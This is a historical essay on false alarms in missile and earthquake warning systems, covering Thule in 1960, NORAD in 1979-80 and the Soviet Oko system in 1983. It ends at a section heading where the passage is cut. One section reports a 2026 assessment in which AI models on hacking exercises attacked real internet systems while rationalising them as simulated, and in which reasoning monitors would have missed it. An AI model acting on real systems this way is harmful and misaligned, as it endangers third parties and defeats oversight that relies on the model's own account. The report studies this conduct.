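# False alarms in automated warning systems and the decisions that rest on them

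## How automated warning works and how it goes wrong

An automated warning system uses sensors and computers to detect a dangerous event, such as a missile attack, a hostile aircraft or an earthquake, and report it to people or machines that can respond. It can raise a false alarm, reporting an event that is not happening, or it can miss an event that is. Engineers can often reduce one kind of error only by accepting more of the other, and since a missed attack or earthquake can kill thousands, they usually accept some false alarms. This is sensible when the response does little harm, but much less so when the response can itself start a war or bring down an airliner.

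One of the best-known false alarms came from Thule, in northwest Greenland, on 5 October 1960, when a new American radar misidentified echoes from the rising Moon as a Soviet missile attack.

### The Moon over Thule

Thule was the first of three sites in the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which the US Air Force built to give at least 15 minutes' notice of missiles coming over the Arctic. The site had begun initial operations only days before the alarm. Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the Air Defense Command's official account, describes four antennas there, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. They sent out radio pulses in two flat fans, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other at 7 degrees. An object crossing a fan returned an echo, which the equipment used to calculate the object's direction, distance and speed.

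A single crossing gives only one point on a missile's path, and the second fan supplied another, as Electronics World's *Ballistic Missile Early Warning System* (August 1960) explained. A missile passes through the upper fan seconds after the lower one, with its motor already off, so two positions and velocities are enough to determine the rest of its flight. The computer could then trace the path back to a launch point and forward to an impact area.

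The Moon is about 384,400 km away, so a radar pulse takes 2.6 seconds to get there and back. An echo from a missile at the edge of the radar's range, about 2,500 nautical miles, takes about 0.03 seconds. A pulse radar normally times each echo from its most recent pulse, so an echo from the Moon can be mistaken for one from a nearby object. According to *Reaching for the Moon*, Time's profile of the BMEWS manager Brainerd Holmes, the Moon's echoes looked just like those of much nearer missiles. *BMEWS* (McManus, 1996), a memoir by a technician on a radar that reached Thule after the alarm, says the angles and speeds did not fit a real threat, but there were so many echoes that they overwhelmed the computer. The alarm at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command in Colorado Springs, went to level five, the highest.

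Nobody had provided for the Moon, although engineers already knew that it reflected radar. The Air Force's 1957 requirement, as Ray summarises it, told the designers to reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, which did not cover the Moon. Yet US Army engineers had bounced radar off the Moon in 1946, in an experiment that ETHW, a wiki of engineering history, traces to a Pentagon directive to look for ways of detecting ballistic missiles. The development radar for BMEWS, at Millstone Hill in Massachusetts, also did pioneering work on lunar detection, according to *Radars for the Detection and Tracking of Ballistic Missiles, Satellites, and Planets*, Stone and Banner's history from the laboratory that ran it. Lack of money may have contributed. The plan for Thule included tracking radars, partly to reduce false alarms, but the Air Force postponed them to save funds, and the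 first was not ready until July 1961.

Smith (1985) argues in *The Limits of Correctness* that a program works on a model of the world, and that a model has to leave things out or nobody could compute with it. When engineers prove a program "correct", they show that it matches a specification written in terms of the same model. Smith gives the example of a program that must find two numbers whose product is a given number. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, which meets the specification but is not what the programmer wanted. By this argument, the Thule software met its specification, and a proof of its correctness would not have revealed that its model left out the Moon, because such a proof does not compare the model with the world.

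Smith denies that the designers were merely careless. That is generous in the case of the Moon, which many radar engineers of the time had used as a target. A list of large objects above the horizon would have prevented that false alarm, but not the ones Thule produced within a year from passing vehicles, maintenance equipment and satellites.

### How the alarm was dismissed

Accounts of the next few minutes differ. Ray, in one of the official accounts, writes that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the computer predicted no impact points. *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, a study for the Defense Department by Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, gives the same reason and adds that Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, reached the same view. The geometry supports this explanation. The Moon took 20 minutes to climb from the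 lower fan to the upper one, while a missile takes seconds. Without a quick second crossing, the computer could not project a path to the ground, and after the first minute or so, the lack of a second crossing was already evidence against missiles.

Stone and Banner write that the discovery was made at the radar site. In their account, an Air Force captain suspected a malfunction, asked NORAD for time, and switched off the transmitter in the sector that was generating the alarms. The echoes stopped, and he inferred that they came from the Moon. The test ruled out a fault in the receiver but not missiles, since their echoes would have stopped as well. If he had noticed that the echoes lingered for two and a half seconds, that would have shown they came from the Moon, but Stone and Banner do not mention it. They also date the alarm to 6 September, before the site had reached initial operation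 according to either official history, so October is the safer date.

In a third version, reported in the newspaper Amerikai Magyar Szó (1961), Air Marshal Slemon, the Canadian in charge of NORAD that day, asked where the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was and was told he was in New York. It made no sense for the Soviet Union to attack while its premier was on American soil. Smith gives much the same account and adds that the system was new and tensions were not especially high. All of this may have happened alongside the check on impact points, which has the best support.

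The retellings are less reliable on the mood and the numbers. Time described bombers poised on the runways and "a frantic flap" across the continent. McManus says the doors of Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground headquarters, were shut for several hours, but in 1960 NORAD still worked from a windowless building at Ent Air Force Base. The count of phantom missiles ranges from "dozens" in Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* to more than a hundred in a television re-creation that Time's *Actuals* reviewed soon afterwards. McManus refers to thousands of threat warnings.

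Some accounts also claim that the system reported an attack with 99.9 per cent certainty. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the figure without a source, and History News Network's *A History of Nuclear False Alarms* repeats it. Neither official history has it, and nor do Stone and Banner. The figure may come from the alarm scale. *Brightness Falls from the Air*, an essay on software failures, describes business visitors at NORAD watching a panel of five lights that was supposed to show the likelihood of an attack, and someone could easily have turned "five out of five" into a percentage. The nearest figure in Ray is a planned 99 per cent chance of detecting a missile raid, which is the chance of an alarm if there is an attack, not the chance of an attack if there is an alarm. The 99.9 per cent figure is best left out until someone finds a document from 1960 that contains it.

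### From sensor to response

Warning systems of every kind pass information along the same chain. A sensor picks up a signal. Processing, now done almost entirely by computer, turns the signal into a claim about the world, such as that missiles are coming from the north. People assess the claim. Someone with the authority to respond decides what to do, and then bombers take off, sirens sound or trains brake.

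The sensor at Thule correctly detected a real object, the Moon, though it was farther away than the sensor was required to detect. The error occurred in processing, which had no category for the Moon, and the people at the assessment stage caught it before anyone had to decide on a response. The links between the stages can also break. Smith mentions that an early attempt to override the Moon problem failed because an iceberg had cut an undersea telephone cable. Ray blames fishing trawlers for cable breaks in the same period, and the second of Thule's two main routes to Colorado was not fully working until September 1961.

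A person can have one of two roles in this chain. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. In BMEWS, according to Stone and Banner, NORAD's staff had to confirm a warning by telephone with the radar site before they could alert the president or the bombers. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a person stops it, as when a ship's crew sets its air-defence guns to fire automatically and an operator watches with a cut-off switch. If the captain at Thule had needed ten minutes to trace the warning to the Moon, a system that required his approval would have waited, but one set to respond after five minutes unless he stopped it would already have acted.

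### Four kinds of false alarm

The Moon alarm was an absurd error, one in which a machine reports with high confidence an interpretation that a person who knew the context would reject at once. Holmes, the project's manager, recognised the Moon from a description over the telephone. A Soviet satellite system made the same kind of error in 1983, when it identified sunlight on clouds as American missiles. Forden describes the incident in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*.

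Most false alarms have more ordinary causes, and some of these soon occurred at Thule. Vehicles driving near the antennas, and signal generators that technicians used to maintain the receivers, put stray electrical signals into the system. These signals were ordinary noise and did not come from any object in the sky. The false reports appeared in only one fan, so they caused little alarm. The Air Force stopped them by fitting suppressors to the vehicles and moving the generators into screened rooms.

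Satellites and their debris were harder to handle because they crossed both fans. A satellite in low orbit coasts much as a missile does, and the main difference is whether its path meets the ground. A small error in measuring speed or angle can change the classification. This is a near-threshold mistake, in which the system applies the right test to a borderline case but gets the wrong result, as a careful person with the same measurements might. Better measurement reduces these mistakes. Moving the threshold does too, but it makes the system miss more real missiles.

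In deception, an adversary chooses the input to cause an error and, unlike noise or the Moon, adapts when engineers close a gap. Wainstein and colleagues note that an enemy could spoof BMEWS or black it out, but that the attempt could itself serve as a sign of attack. The Air Force asked for ten countermeasures against jamming, costing over $40 million.

Moving the threshold would have done little to prevent false alarms from the Moon, because its echoes were strong and plentiful, and more echoes raised the alarm level. The system needed other information to rule them out. RCA, the main contractor, had proposed a test based on an object's orbit, which removed most of the Moon alarms but not all. A member of a team from Lincoln Laboratory, where BMEWS's basic design originated, then realized that the radar could change frequency about every two seconds, so that the receiver would be tuned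 to a different frequency by the time an echo returned from the Moon. McManus recalls that these changes left the receivers slightly off tune, so that warning lights in the control room routinely went from green to yellow. A receiver that is off tune is a little more likely to miss something, so reducing false alarms slightly increased the risk of a miss.

### How much time there is

An intercontinental missile takes 33 to 46 minutes to fly from the Soviet Union to the United States, according to Ray. Radar can detect the missile only once it has climbed above the horizon, so BMEWS was expected to give between 15 and 37 minutes of warning. Wainstein and colleagues estimate that satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust later raised the minimum to roughly 27 minutes. For a missile launched from a submarine off the American coast, they estimate that coastal radars would give three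 to seven minutes of warning. Britain expected four minutes of warning for medium-range missiles from the east.

A president would have only part of that time to decide. Wright estimates perhaps 10 minutes for a land-based attack. The National Security Archive's *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former defence secretary, that gives three to seven minutes.

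Air defence crews have even less time. An aircraft at 900 km/h covers 15 km a minute, so a crew that first detects it at 60 km has four minutes to identify it. A sea-skimming missile at 1,000 km/h may come over a ship's radar horizon only 30 km away, giving the crew under two minutes, or well under a minute if the missile is supersonic.

Earthquake warning systems can give seconds of warning because the first, weaker waves travel at about 6 km a second and the damaging ones at about 3.5. If a sensor is 20 km from the source, the first waves reach it after about 3 seconds. If the computer needs another 4, the alert goes out at 7 seconds. Strong shaking reaches a city 100 km from the source at about 29 seconds, so the city gets around 22 seconds of warning, while a town 25 km away gets practically none.

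The human steps are slow compared with these figures. A telephone call to the radar site, a captain's check and a conference of officers each take minutes. Once designers have made the sensors and data links as fast as they can, they usually save more time by letting the computer do the assessment, and then by letting it start the response. There are few objections to this for earthquake warnings, because nobody can confer in 20 seconds and a false alarm only makes a train late.

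Weapons are different because their effects may be impossible to undo. Wainstein and colleagues point out that Strategic Air Command could launch its bombers on an ambiguous warning and then recall them, which it could not do with missiles. Bombers therefore relieved some of the pressure on the people assessing warnings. Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after an attack is detected and before its warheads land. This policy restores all of that pressure.

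Smith thought the argument over whether a person or a machine should make such a decision missed the point, because with only a few seconds to decide, either one must act on a partial model with no chance to discover what the model leaves out. Smith suggested that arms negotiators look for ways to slow the weapons down. In the 1960s, the Pentagon sought more time through satellites that could detect a launch sooner. Wainstein and colleagues report that officials hoped mainly to learn what kind of attack was under way, more than to gain the extra minutes. With radar alone, they might have had to order retaliation knowing little more than that some number of warheads was coming.

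## Test data and broken parts mistaken for an attack

The radar at Thule had detected a real object, but in 1979 and 1980 NORAD's computers reported Soviet missile attacks four times when the sensors had detected nothing. Software written to imitate an attack caused the false alarm on 9 November 1979. A faulty 46-cent electronic part caused the other three, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980.

By this time NORAD had moved into Cheyenne Mountain, where a computer system called 427M combined the reports from satellites and radars. It sent the results to three other command posts: Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and an alternate centre at Fort Ritchie. These posts also received satellite data and some radar data directly rather than through NORAD's computers.

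*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Senators Hart and Goldwater, 1980) describes three levels of conference for judging a warning. In a missile display conference, the duty officers at the four posts discuss a doubtful report. A threat assessment conference brings in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and can order steps to protect the forces. The last level, the missile attack conference, includes the president.

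### A simulated attack on live screens

At 10:50 a.m. Washington time on 9 November 1979, someone at NORAD loaded a tape simulating a missile attack for a computer test. The time comes from a Pentagon statement quoted in a British government note published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation. The simulated attack passed into the live warning display, and the 427M computer system automatically sent it to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as it would any other warning. According to the National Security Archive, the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

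Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote an explanation for President Carter. Colonel William Odom, military assistant to national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, passed it on within the White House in *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the attack was spurious, and they properly began the procedure for a mass raid. The Pentagon centre called a threat assessment conference. Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed inconsistencies. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars, which were working normally, had detected no missiles, and the satellites had detected no launches. The conference dismissed the attack in under six minutes.

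Ten fighters had already taken off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, an aircraft from which the president could direct a nuclear war, had also taken off, but the president was not on board. Two British headquarters had raised their state of alert.

Accounts differ on whether American nuclear forces went on alert. The Harvard Crimson's *How Likely Is Accidental Nuclear War* (1981) reports that the crews of about 1,000 Minuteman missiles did, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, reports that bombers and missiles were on full alert. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated a nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered any nuclear force to a higher alert. Brown had reason to be reassuring, but his account is probably the right one, because he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the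 false alarm, to a president who could check what he said.

The simulated attack was hard to dismiss because people had designed it to look real. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that operators saw the unmistakable pattern of an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. It appeared at several command posts at once, so it did not look like a local fault. An officer who asked whether the attack made military sense, or whether other posts saw it too, would have become more worried. To expose the error, officers had to check the sensors themselves rather than the display.

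Nobody ever established how the test scenario got into the live display. Early press reports blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, since the test was intentional. NORAD could not reproduce the failure in four months of tests and analysis, and in March 1980 its commander was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had been at fault.

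NORAD changed its procedures, but test data soon entered the system as real again. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) describes two further cases, on 5 and 6 March. In the first, a new radar's computer matched a simulated target to a real one. In the second, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia put a switch in the wrong position. This time a NORAD general was supervising each test. For the second, the organisers had also notified every user 72 hours ahead, switched on lights to mark a test, and kept a telephone line open between the posts. The new precautions did not keep test data out of the live system, but they helped officers recognise both errors immediately, and no forces moved.

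### Twos in place of zeros

The errors that caused the 1980 alarms were introduced after the computers had finished their analysis. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other posts so that each could see its line was working. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. A small computer called a multiplexer assembled the messages. One of its chips began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, in different parts of the message and on different lines. In the common binary codes for digits, 0 and 2 differ by a single bit, which may be why the errors were always twos.

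NORAD's own display received its data by another route, so it did not show the false attack. The officers there could not see what their system was sending to everyone else.

On 28 May, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, and a different number appeared at Fort Ritchie. NORAD began a technical investigation, but nobody moved any forces. Brown gave Carter these details in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), which also contains much of what is known about the two longer alarms.

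The next false alarm started at about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June. SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later many more; Brown gives the figure as 200. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. In less than two minutes SAC sounded the alarm anyway, and its bomber and tanker crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. SAC did this even for warnings it knew were doubtful, because bombers still on the ground when missiles arrive cannot escape.

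The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first false count, SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles, supposedly detected by BMEWS. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's showed 200. The duty officer there called a missile display conference, and soon his screen showed 220 intercontinental missiles that had apparently all landed already.

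Hart and Goldwater found that every post had judged the data false within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow any sequence that a real attack would produce, and the posts were seeing different things. The chip's errors were not designed to resemble an attack, so they failed all three checks. In November, only the sensor check had been much use.

Even so, this alarm took 32 minutes to end, while the November conference reached its verdict on the more realistic one in under six. The false counts kept coming while officers hunted for their source. The Pentagon's duty officer eventually raised the discussion to a threat assessment conference, which according to Hart and Goldwater was meant to close the matter and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling that conference triggered protective steps. The Pacific Command's airborne command post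 prepared for take-off, left the ground after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed up for several hours. In Washington, according to a fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) sent to Brown, the president's airborne command post had taxied into position before the Pentagon told it to hold.

### The failed software trap

Engineers then tried to reproduce the fault. NORAD's *3/6 June False Indications*, a talking paper from that July, records that they studied the data recordings, installed a "software trap" meant to detect the error and stop false data from going out, and returned the computers to their 3 June configuration. They were trying to trigger a false attack warning on the system that the other command posts were relying on, and the trap was untried.

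The fault returned at 3:38 in the afternoon on 6 June, and the trap did not catch it at once. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, and different numbers appeared at the Pentagon and Fort Ritchie. SAC's crews started their engines again. The officers handled the alarm faster this time. A missile display conference met within two minutes, NORAD immediately reported that it had no confidence in the data, and SAC ended its alert after 17 minutes. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980) notes that there was no threat assessment conference and that the president's airborne command post did not move.

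Brown did not tell Carter why the trap had failed, but the timing suggests a reason. The fact sheet Carter saw on 5 June listed the cause of the first alarm as undetermined, so the programmers were working from the symptoms of 3 June. That alarm had opened with submarine-launched missiles, but the second opened with intercontinental ones, and a program that looked for the earlier pattern could easily have missed the later one. The location of the fault may also have mattered, because a trap that inspected messages before they reached the multiplexer would have found only correct zeros.

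NORAD soon added a check that compares what goes into the multiplexer with what comes out, so it does not depend on guessing where the twos will appear. It also added error-detecting codes. The simplest is a parity bit, which records whether a message has an odd or even number of ones. If a single zero becomes a two, one bit changes, the parity no longer matches, and the receiver can reject the message. If two zeros become twos, as in 2,020, the changes cancel out and a parity bit for the whole message misses them. NORAD therefore also used a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender performs a kind of long division on the message and attaches the remainder. The receiver repeats the division, and almost any pattern of changed bits produces a different remainder.

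### The repairs

The other repairs were simpler. NORAD changed the messages that tested the lines so that they contained only the state of the line, with no space for numbers of missiles. It gave its own staff a display of what they were transmitting and an alarm that sounded if a real attack message went out. SAC's duty officer, who had been ordered to alert the bombers at any indication of an attack, now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data first in most cases. In the meantime, NORAD switched to a backup computer with entirely different hardware and software, and the posts kept a voice line open.

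The biggest change was a separate facility for running tests. NORAD had asked for a computer for this purpose before November 1979, and its officers later told Hart that they had been refused for lack of funds. After the alarms, approvals that normally took 12 to 18 months took less than two. The new facility, electrically and physically separate from Cheyenne Mountain, began work on 29 September 1980. The GAO's 1981 report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* concluded that the facility should prevent a repeat of the 1979 error and that the changes to the messages should prevent a repeat of the June errors. It also considered the military's standard computers, which NORAD had to use, inadequate for the job. Hart and Goldwater had similarly complained that missile-warning computers were bought under the same rules as payroll computers, and that the system that came into use in 1979 dated from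 a 1968 plan.

The evidence that the chip caused the June alarms was weaker than the repairs suggest. Investigators found tarnish on its pins, but four separate analyses ruled that out as the cause. In July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspect circuit fail again in tests. Nobody could reproduce the 1979 failure either, so it was sensible to concentrate on repairs that would contain an error from any source. The new message format, for example, would have prevented the June alarms whether or not the chip caused them.

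### The 3 a.m. telephone call

The best-known story about these alarms may not have happened as people tell it. Robert Gates tells it in his memoir as he heard it from Brzezinski. Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski expected everyone to be dead within half an hour, so he did not wake his wife. One minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

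The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated the call to 9 November 1979, which fits Gates's mention of exercise tapes, but that day's alarm began at 10:50 in the morning. Kimball moves the call to 3 June 1980, which roughly fits the hour and also fits the sudden jump in numbers. However, the mention of exercise tapes doesn't fit the June date, because a faulty chip caused that alarm.

Odom's own notes add to the doubt. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) describes a documented early-morning call on 3 October 1979, in which the Pentagon told Odom that a radar had detected a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. Hart and Goldwater identify the object as a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. Odom told Brzezinski that the call was chilling and had made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes. On 3 June he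 wrote that he had monitored the conference call the night before and found it eerie. Neither note, as the Archive presents it, records Odom waking Brzezinski. He may have done so without writing it down, but it seems more likely that someone's memory combined several alarms over the years. The story is therefore weak evidence of how close any one alarm came to a president's decision.

### How close the alarms came to war

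Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. People had assessed the data correctly at every stage, and starting a bomber's engines was a precaution, with many more decisions needed before an attack. No missile attack conference, the stage that includes the president, had ever met. In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings*, Huessy uses their findings to argue that later writers have greatly exaggerated the danger.

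Others give more weight to the fact that crews were in their bombers and command posts were in the air. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, argues that the same errors could have ended worse at a time of tension or during Soviet missile tests. This was a realistic possibility, since on 15 March 1980 a Soviet training exercise launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands, and the track of one was unusual enough to trigger a threat assessment conference on its own. If the chip had failed that day, the officers would have had real launches on their sensors as well as false ones on their screens, and would have lost their best reason for dismissing the alarm.

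Another concern was how the Soviet Union would interpret American precautions. Five days after the November alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the June alarms, journalists asked whether Soviet officials might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, and a Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

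The senators are probably right about the events. Nobody with authority to launch a weapon is known to have believed the warnings, and officers had good reasons to reject them within minutes. But the lack of a missile attack conference shows only that the earlier stages worked on these few occasions, in peacetime, when the sensors showed no attack. Brown was confident that the safeguards would prevent any irreversible action, but he called the situation "very serious" and told Carter that the failures had further weakened his confidence in the computers.

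Brown also worried that people might ignore a real alarm after repeated false ones. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the controllers could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it. Precautions like those of March 1980 carry a similar risk. Officers who know a test is under way will recognise test data quickly, but they may take longer to recognise data from any other source.

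### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026 by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a case of this opposite mistake involving AI models. The models were taking part in hacking exercises in which each had to find a piece of secret information on another computer. They had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the internet, and two of them took the real internet for a simulated one.

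The clearest misreading was by Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic took each result the model had received from the systems it contacted and showed it to separate copies of the model, without the rest of the record. These copies judged 79% of the results to be from real systems. During the exercise, the model had clearly labelled about 1% of them as real, described 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the other 27%. So the model could recognise the evidence when it saw each result separately, but not in the context of the exercise.

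In its written reasoning, the model explained away evidence that the internet was real. It wrote that a website's protection against automated sign-ups "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it was fairly confident that the internet was simulated. When it came across many real websites, it concluded that the simulation was very elaborate. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company's first report, adds that the model took the computers' correct 2026 date as proof that someone had staged the scene. Hardly any evidence could correct this reasoning, because a good simulation would also contain realistic websites and dates.

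An internal research model was more careful but still reached the wrong answer. It tested at length whether the internet was real and concluded that it was working inside a sealed replica. Some of its evidence pointed that way, such as implausibly fast replies. But a separate copy judged that 66% of the evidence favoured a real internet, while the model had counted only 31%. When Anthropic reran the deliberation, the model concluded that it was in a simulation 75% of the time, so the first result was not just bad luck. Much later, the model came across a company name that it recognised as real, and stopped.

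A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target.

In its first report, in July, Anthropic treated the errors as fairly innocent. It said the models had been told they were in a simulation and believed it, "arguably reasonably". In September the company withdrew this explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said. It now describes their reasoning as biased towards continuing the task.

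The experiments on Mythos 5 support the change of view. Anthropic paused the record at different points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Early on, the model acknowledged the possibility in up to 88% of answers, but this fell to nearly zero after it had committed to a plan. In one exchange it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% or less, although it had learned nothing new. Stronger signs that the target was real made the model more likely to write that the internet might be real, but hardly changed what it did. It abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet.

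It is harder to say whether the model in some sense knew its surroundings were real. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity with a tool that produces descriptions of it. In 19% of the steps where the model called its surroundings simulated, the tool's description suggested they were real. Such tools can produce false descriptions, and Anthropic treats this as weak evidence. It has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, to investigate further.

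The software meant to catch such a misreading could also repeat it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of reckless behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 case because they relied on the model's mistaken account of the situation and so judged that nothing real was at stake. In November 1979, by contrast, officers at SAC could compare NORAD's display with data that came straight from the sensors.

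Anthropic has since added exercises that contain signs of both simulation and reality to the tests it runs before releasing a model. It believes none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. NORAD adopted much the same remedy when it moved its testing out of Cheyenne Mountain.

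## Confident errors on unfamiliar signals

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet computer reported that the United States had launched five missiles, and gave the report its highest reliability rating. The satellite that supplied the data had probably detected sunlight reflecting off clouds. NORAD's officers had dismissed the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by checking that their sensors had detected nothing, but the Soviet satellite had detected a real signal, which the computer misread.

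### Sunlight over a missile field

The satellite belonged to a system called Oko, Russian for "eye", which the Soviet Union had accepted for service only the previous December. According to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000), Soviet radars could give the country's leaders up to 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack, and the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30.

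American warning satellites looked down at the Earth, but Oko's looked across its edge, so that a rising missile would appear against black space. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, calculates that this worked only while the satellite was less than about 12 degrees above the horizon as seen from the missile. Each satellite was in position for about six hours a day, so the system needed at least four for continuous coverage.

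The sideways view was also meant to reduce reflected sunlight, because light from clouds and snow had to cross a long stretch of air to reach the satellite. Forden and colleagues believe that the detectors used infrared wavelengths of about 2.7 or 4.3 micrometres. Hot water vapour and carbon dioxide in a missile's exhaust shine brightly in these bands, while the same gases in the cold atmosphere absorb sunlight. The air also hid the missile until it reached an altitude of 10–15 km at the shorter wavelength or 30–40 km at the longer. The designers accepted this delay of about a minute to reduce false alarms.

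On the night of the alarm, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, high above northern Europe. Forden and colleagues worked out that a line from the satellite through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, which had a large field of nuclear missiles, would have pointed at the Sun. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but in this alignment they could act as mirrors and send far more of it towards the satellite. High clouds would also have been above most of the air that was supposed to absorb the light. The shallow angle that normally kept the background dark had made it much brighter, and the count of missiles rose as one cloud after another reflected the sunlight.

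Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess. The part about sunlight has other support, since a Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misprocessed the signal in difficult lighting (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). The clouds over Malmstrom are inferred from the geometry. The Soviet response is consistent with that inference. In 1984 the Soviet Union began keeping a satellite over the Atlantic that viewed the missile fields from a second angle, and a cloud that reflects the Sun into one satellite is unlikely to reflect it into the other at the same moment.

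The published accounts disagree on how many satellites the system had and how high they climbed. Forden and colleagues describe nine satellites that climbed to about 32,000 km, while Podvig counts seven in September 1983 and puts the top of the orbit at 39,700 km. Podvig's height is better because both accounts say the satellites circled the Earth every 12 hours, and an orbit with the heights that Forden and colleagues give would take less than ten.

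Unlike the builders of the Thule radar, who had not accounted for the Moon, Oko's designers knew that sunlight would be a problem and chose the viewing angle partly for that reason. They also planned for several satellites to watch the same area at once, so that direct sunlight or reflections would be less likely to blind them all. It is unclear whether a second satellite was in a position to watch Montana that night.

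### Petrov's reasons for doubt

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' command centre south of Moscow. Thirty years later, in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, he recalled a siren and a red screen with the word "launch" on it. The system then reported four more launches, and the computer changed its alert to "missile strike". Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction.

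Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because it showed only five missiles. He had been taught that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles would have left the Soviet Union able to retaliate. This was a good argument, but it worked partly by luck, because the number of apparent missiles depended on the clouds. Forden suggests that if the glint had produced hundreds of apparent launches, the Soviet Union might have fired its own missiles by mistake.

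Petrov also distrusted the system because it was new, and its record supports his distrust. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven had worked for more than 100 days, and the programme had had persistent software problems.

The third reason in many accounts, including Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, is that ground radars had detected nothing. The strength of this evidence depends on when Petrov checked. A missile from Montana would not have risen above the radars' horizon until roughly halfway through its flight, so the radars would have detected nothing in the first few minutes even if there had been an attack. Petrov told the BBC that he felt sure only after 23 minutes, when nothing had happened.

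Petrov had better evidence from the satellite itself. Besides the main detector, it carried smaller telescopes that sent operators a picture in visible and infrared light. According to Podvig, the crew checked the equipment and software and found no fault, but the picture did not confirm any launches. The BBC mentions "satellite radar operators" who had registered no missiles. Oko's satellites carried telescopes, not radars, so Petrov may have been describing the people who watched this picture.

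Petrov also told the BBC that he doubted the alert because it was so strong. A reported launch had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he doubted that a real target could have passed them all in those conditions. The checks may have been weaker evidence than their number suggests. If most of them examined the same bright spot for signs of a missile, a spot that looked enough like a missile to pass one check would probably pass the others.

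The highest reliability rating, the number of checks and Petrov's reasoning all come from Petrov himself, who did not talk about the incident for ten years. Podvig warns that almost no documents on Soviet nuclear accidents are available, and that most of the evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Petrov's account is plausible, and others confirm the alarm and the investigation, but he could have misremembered the exact figures.

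Petrov told Time in 2015, in an article that the AI Incident Database reproduces, that he had put the chance of a real attack at 50-50. Contrary to some accounts, he did not keep the alarm to himself. Podvig thinks the computer had already sent it to the General Staff when Petrov passed on his judgement that it was false. The army later reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook. Petrov believed the investigators wanted a scapegoat for a system that had been rushed into service.

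The evidence does not establish the popular claim that Petrov saved the world. Podvig finds no sign that senior officers were ready to believe the alarm, and thinks they would probably have recognised it as false. Even if they had believed it, Soviet procedure was to prepare the communication lines for a launch order and then wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig therefore calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated".

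### A falling object and a research rocket

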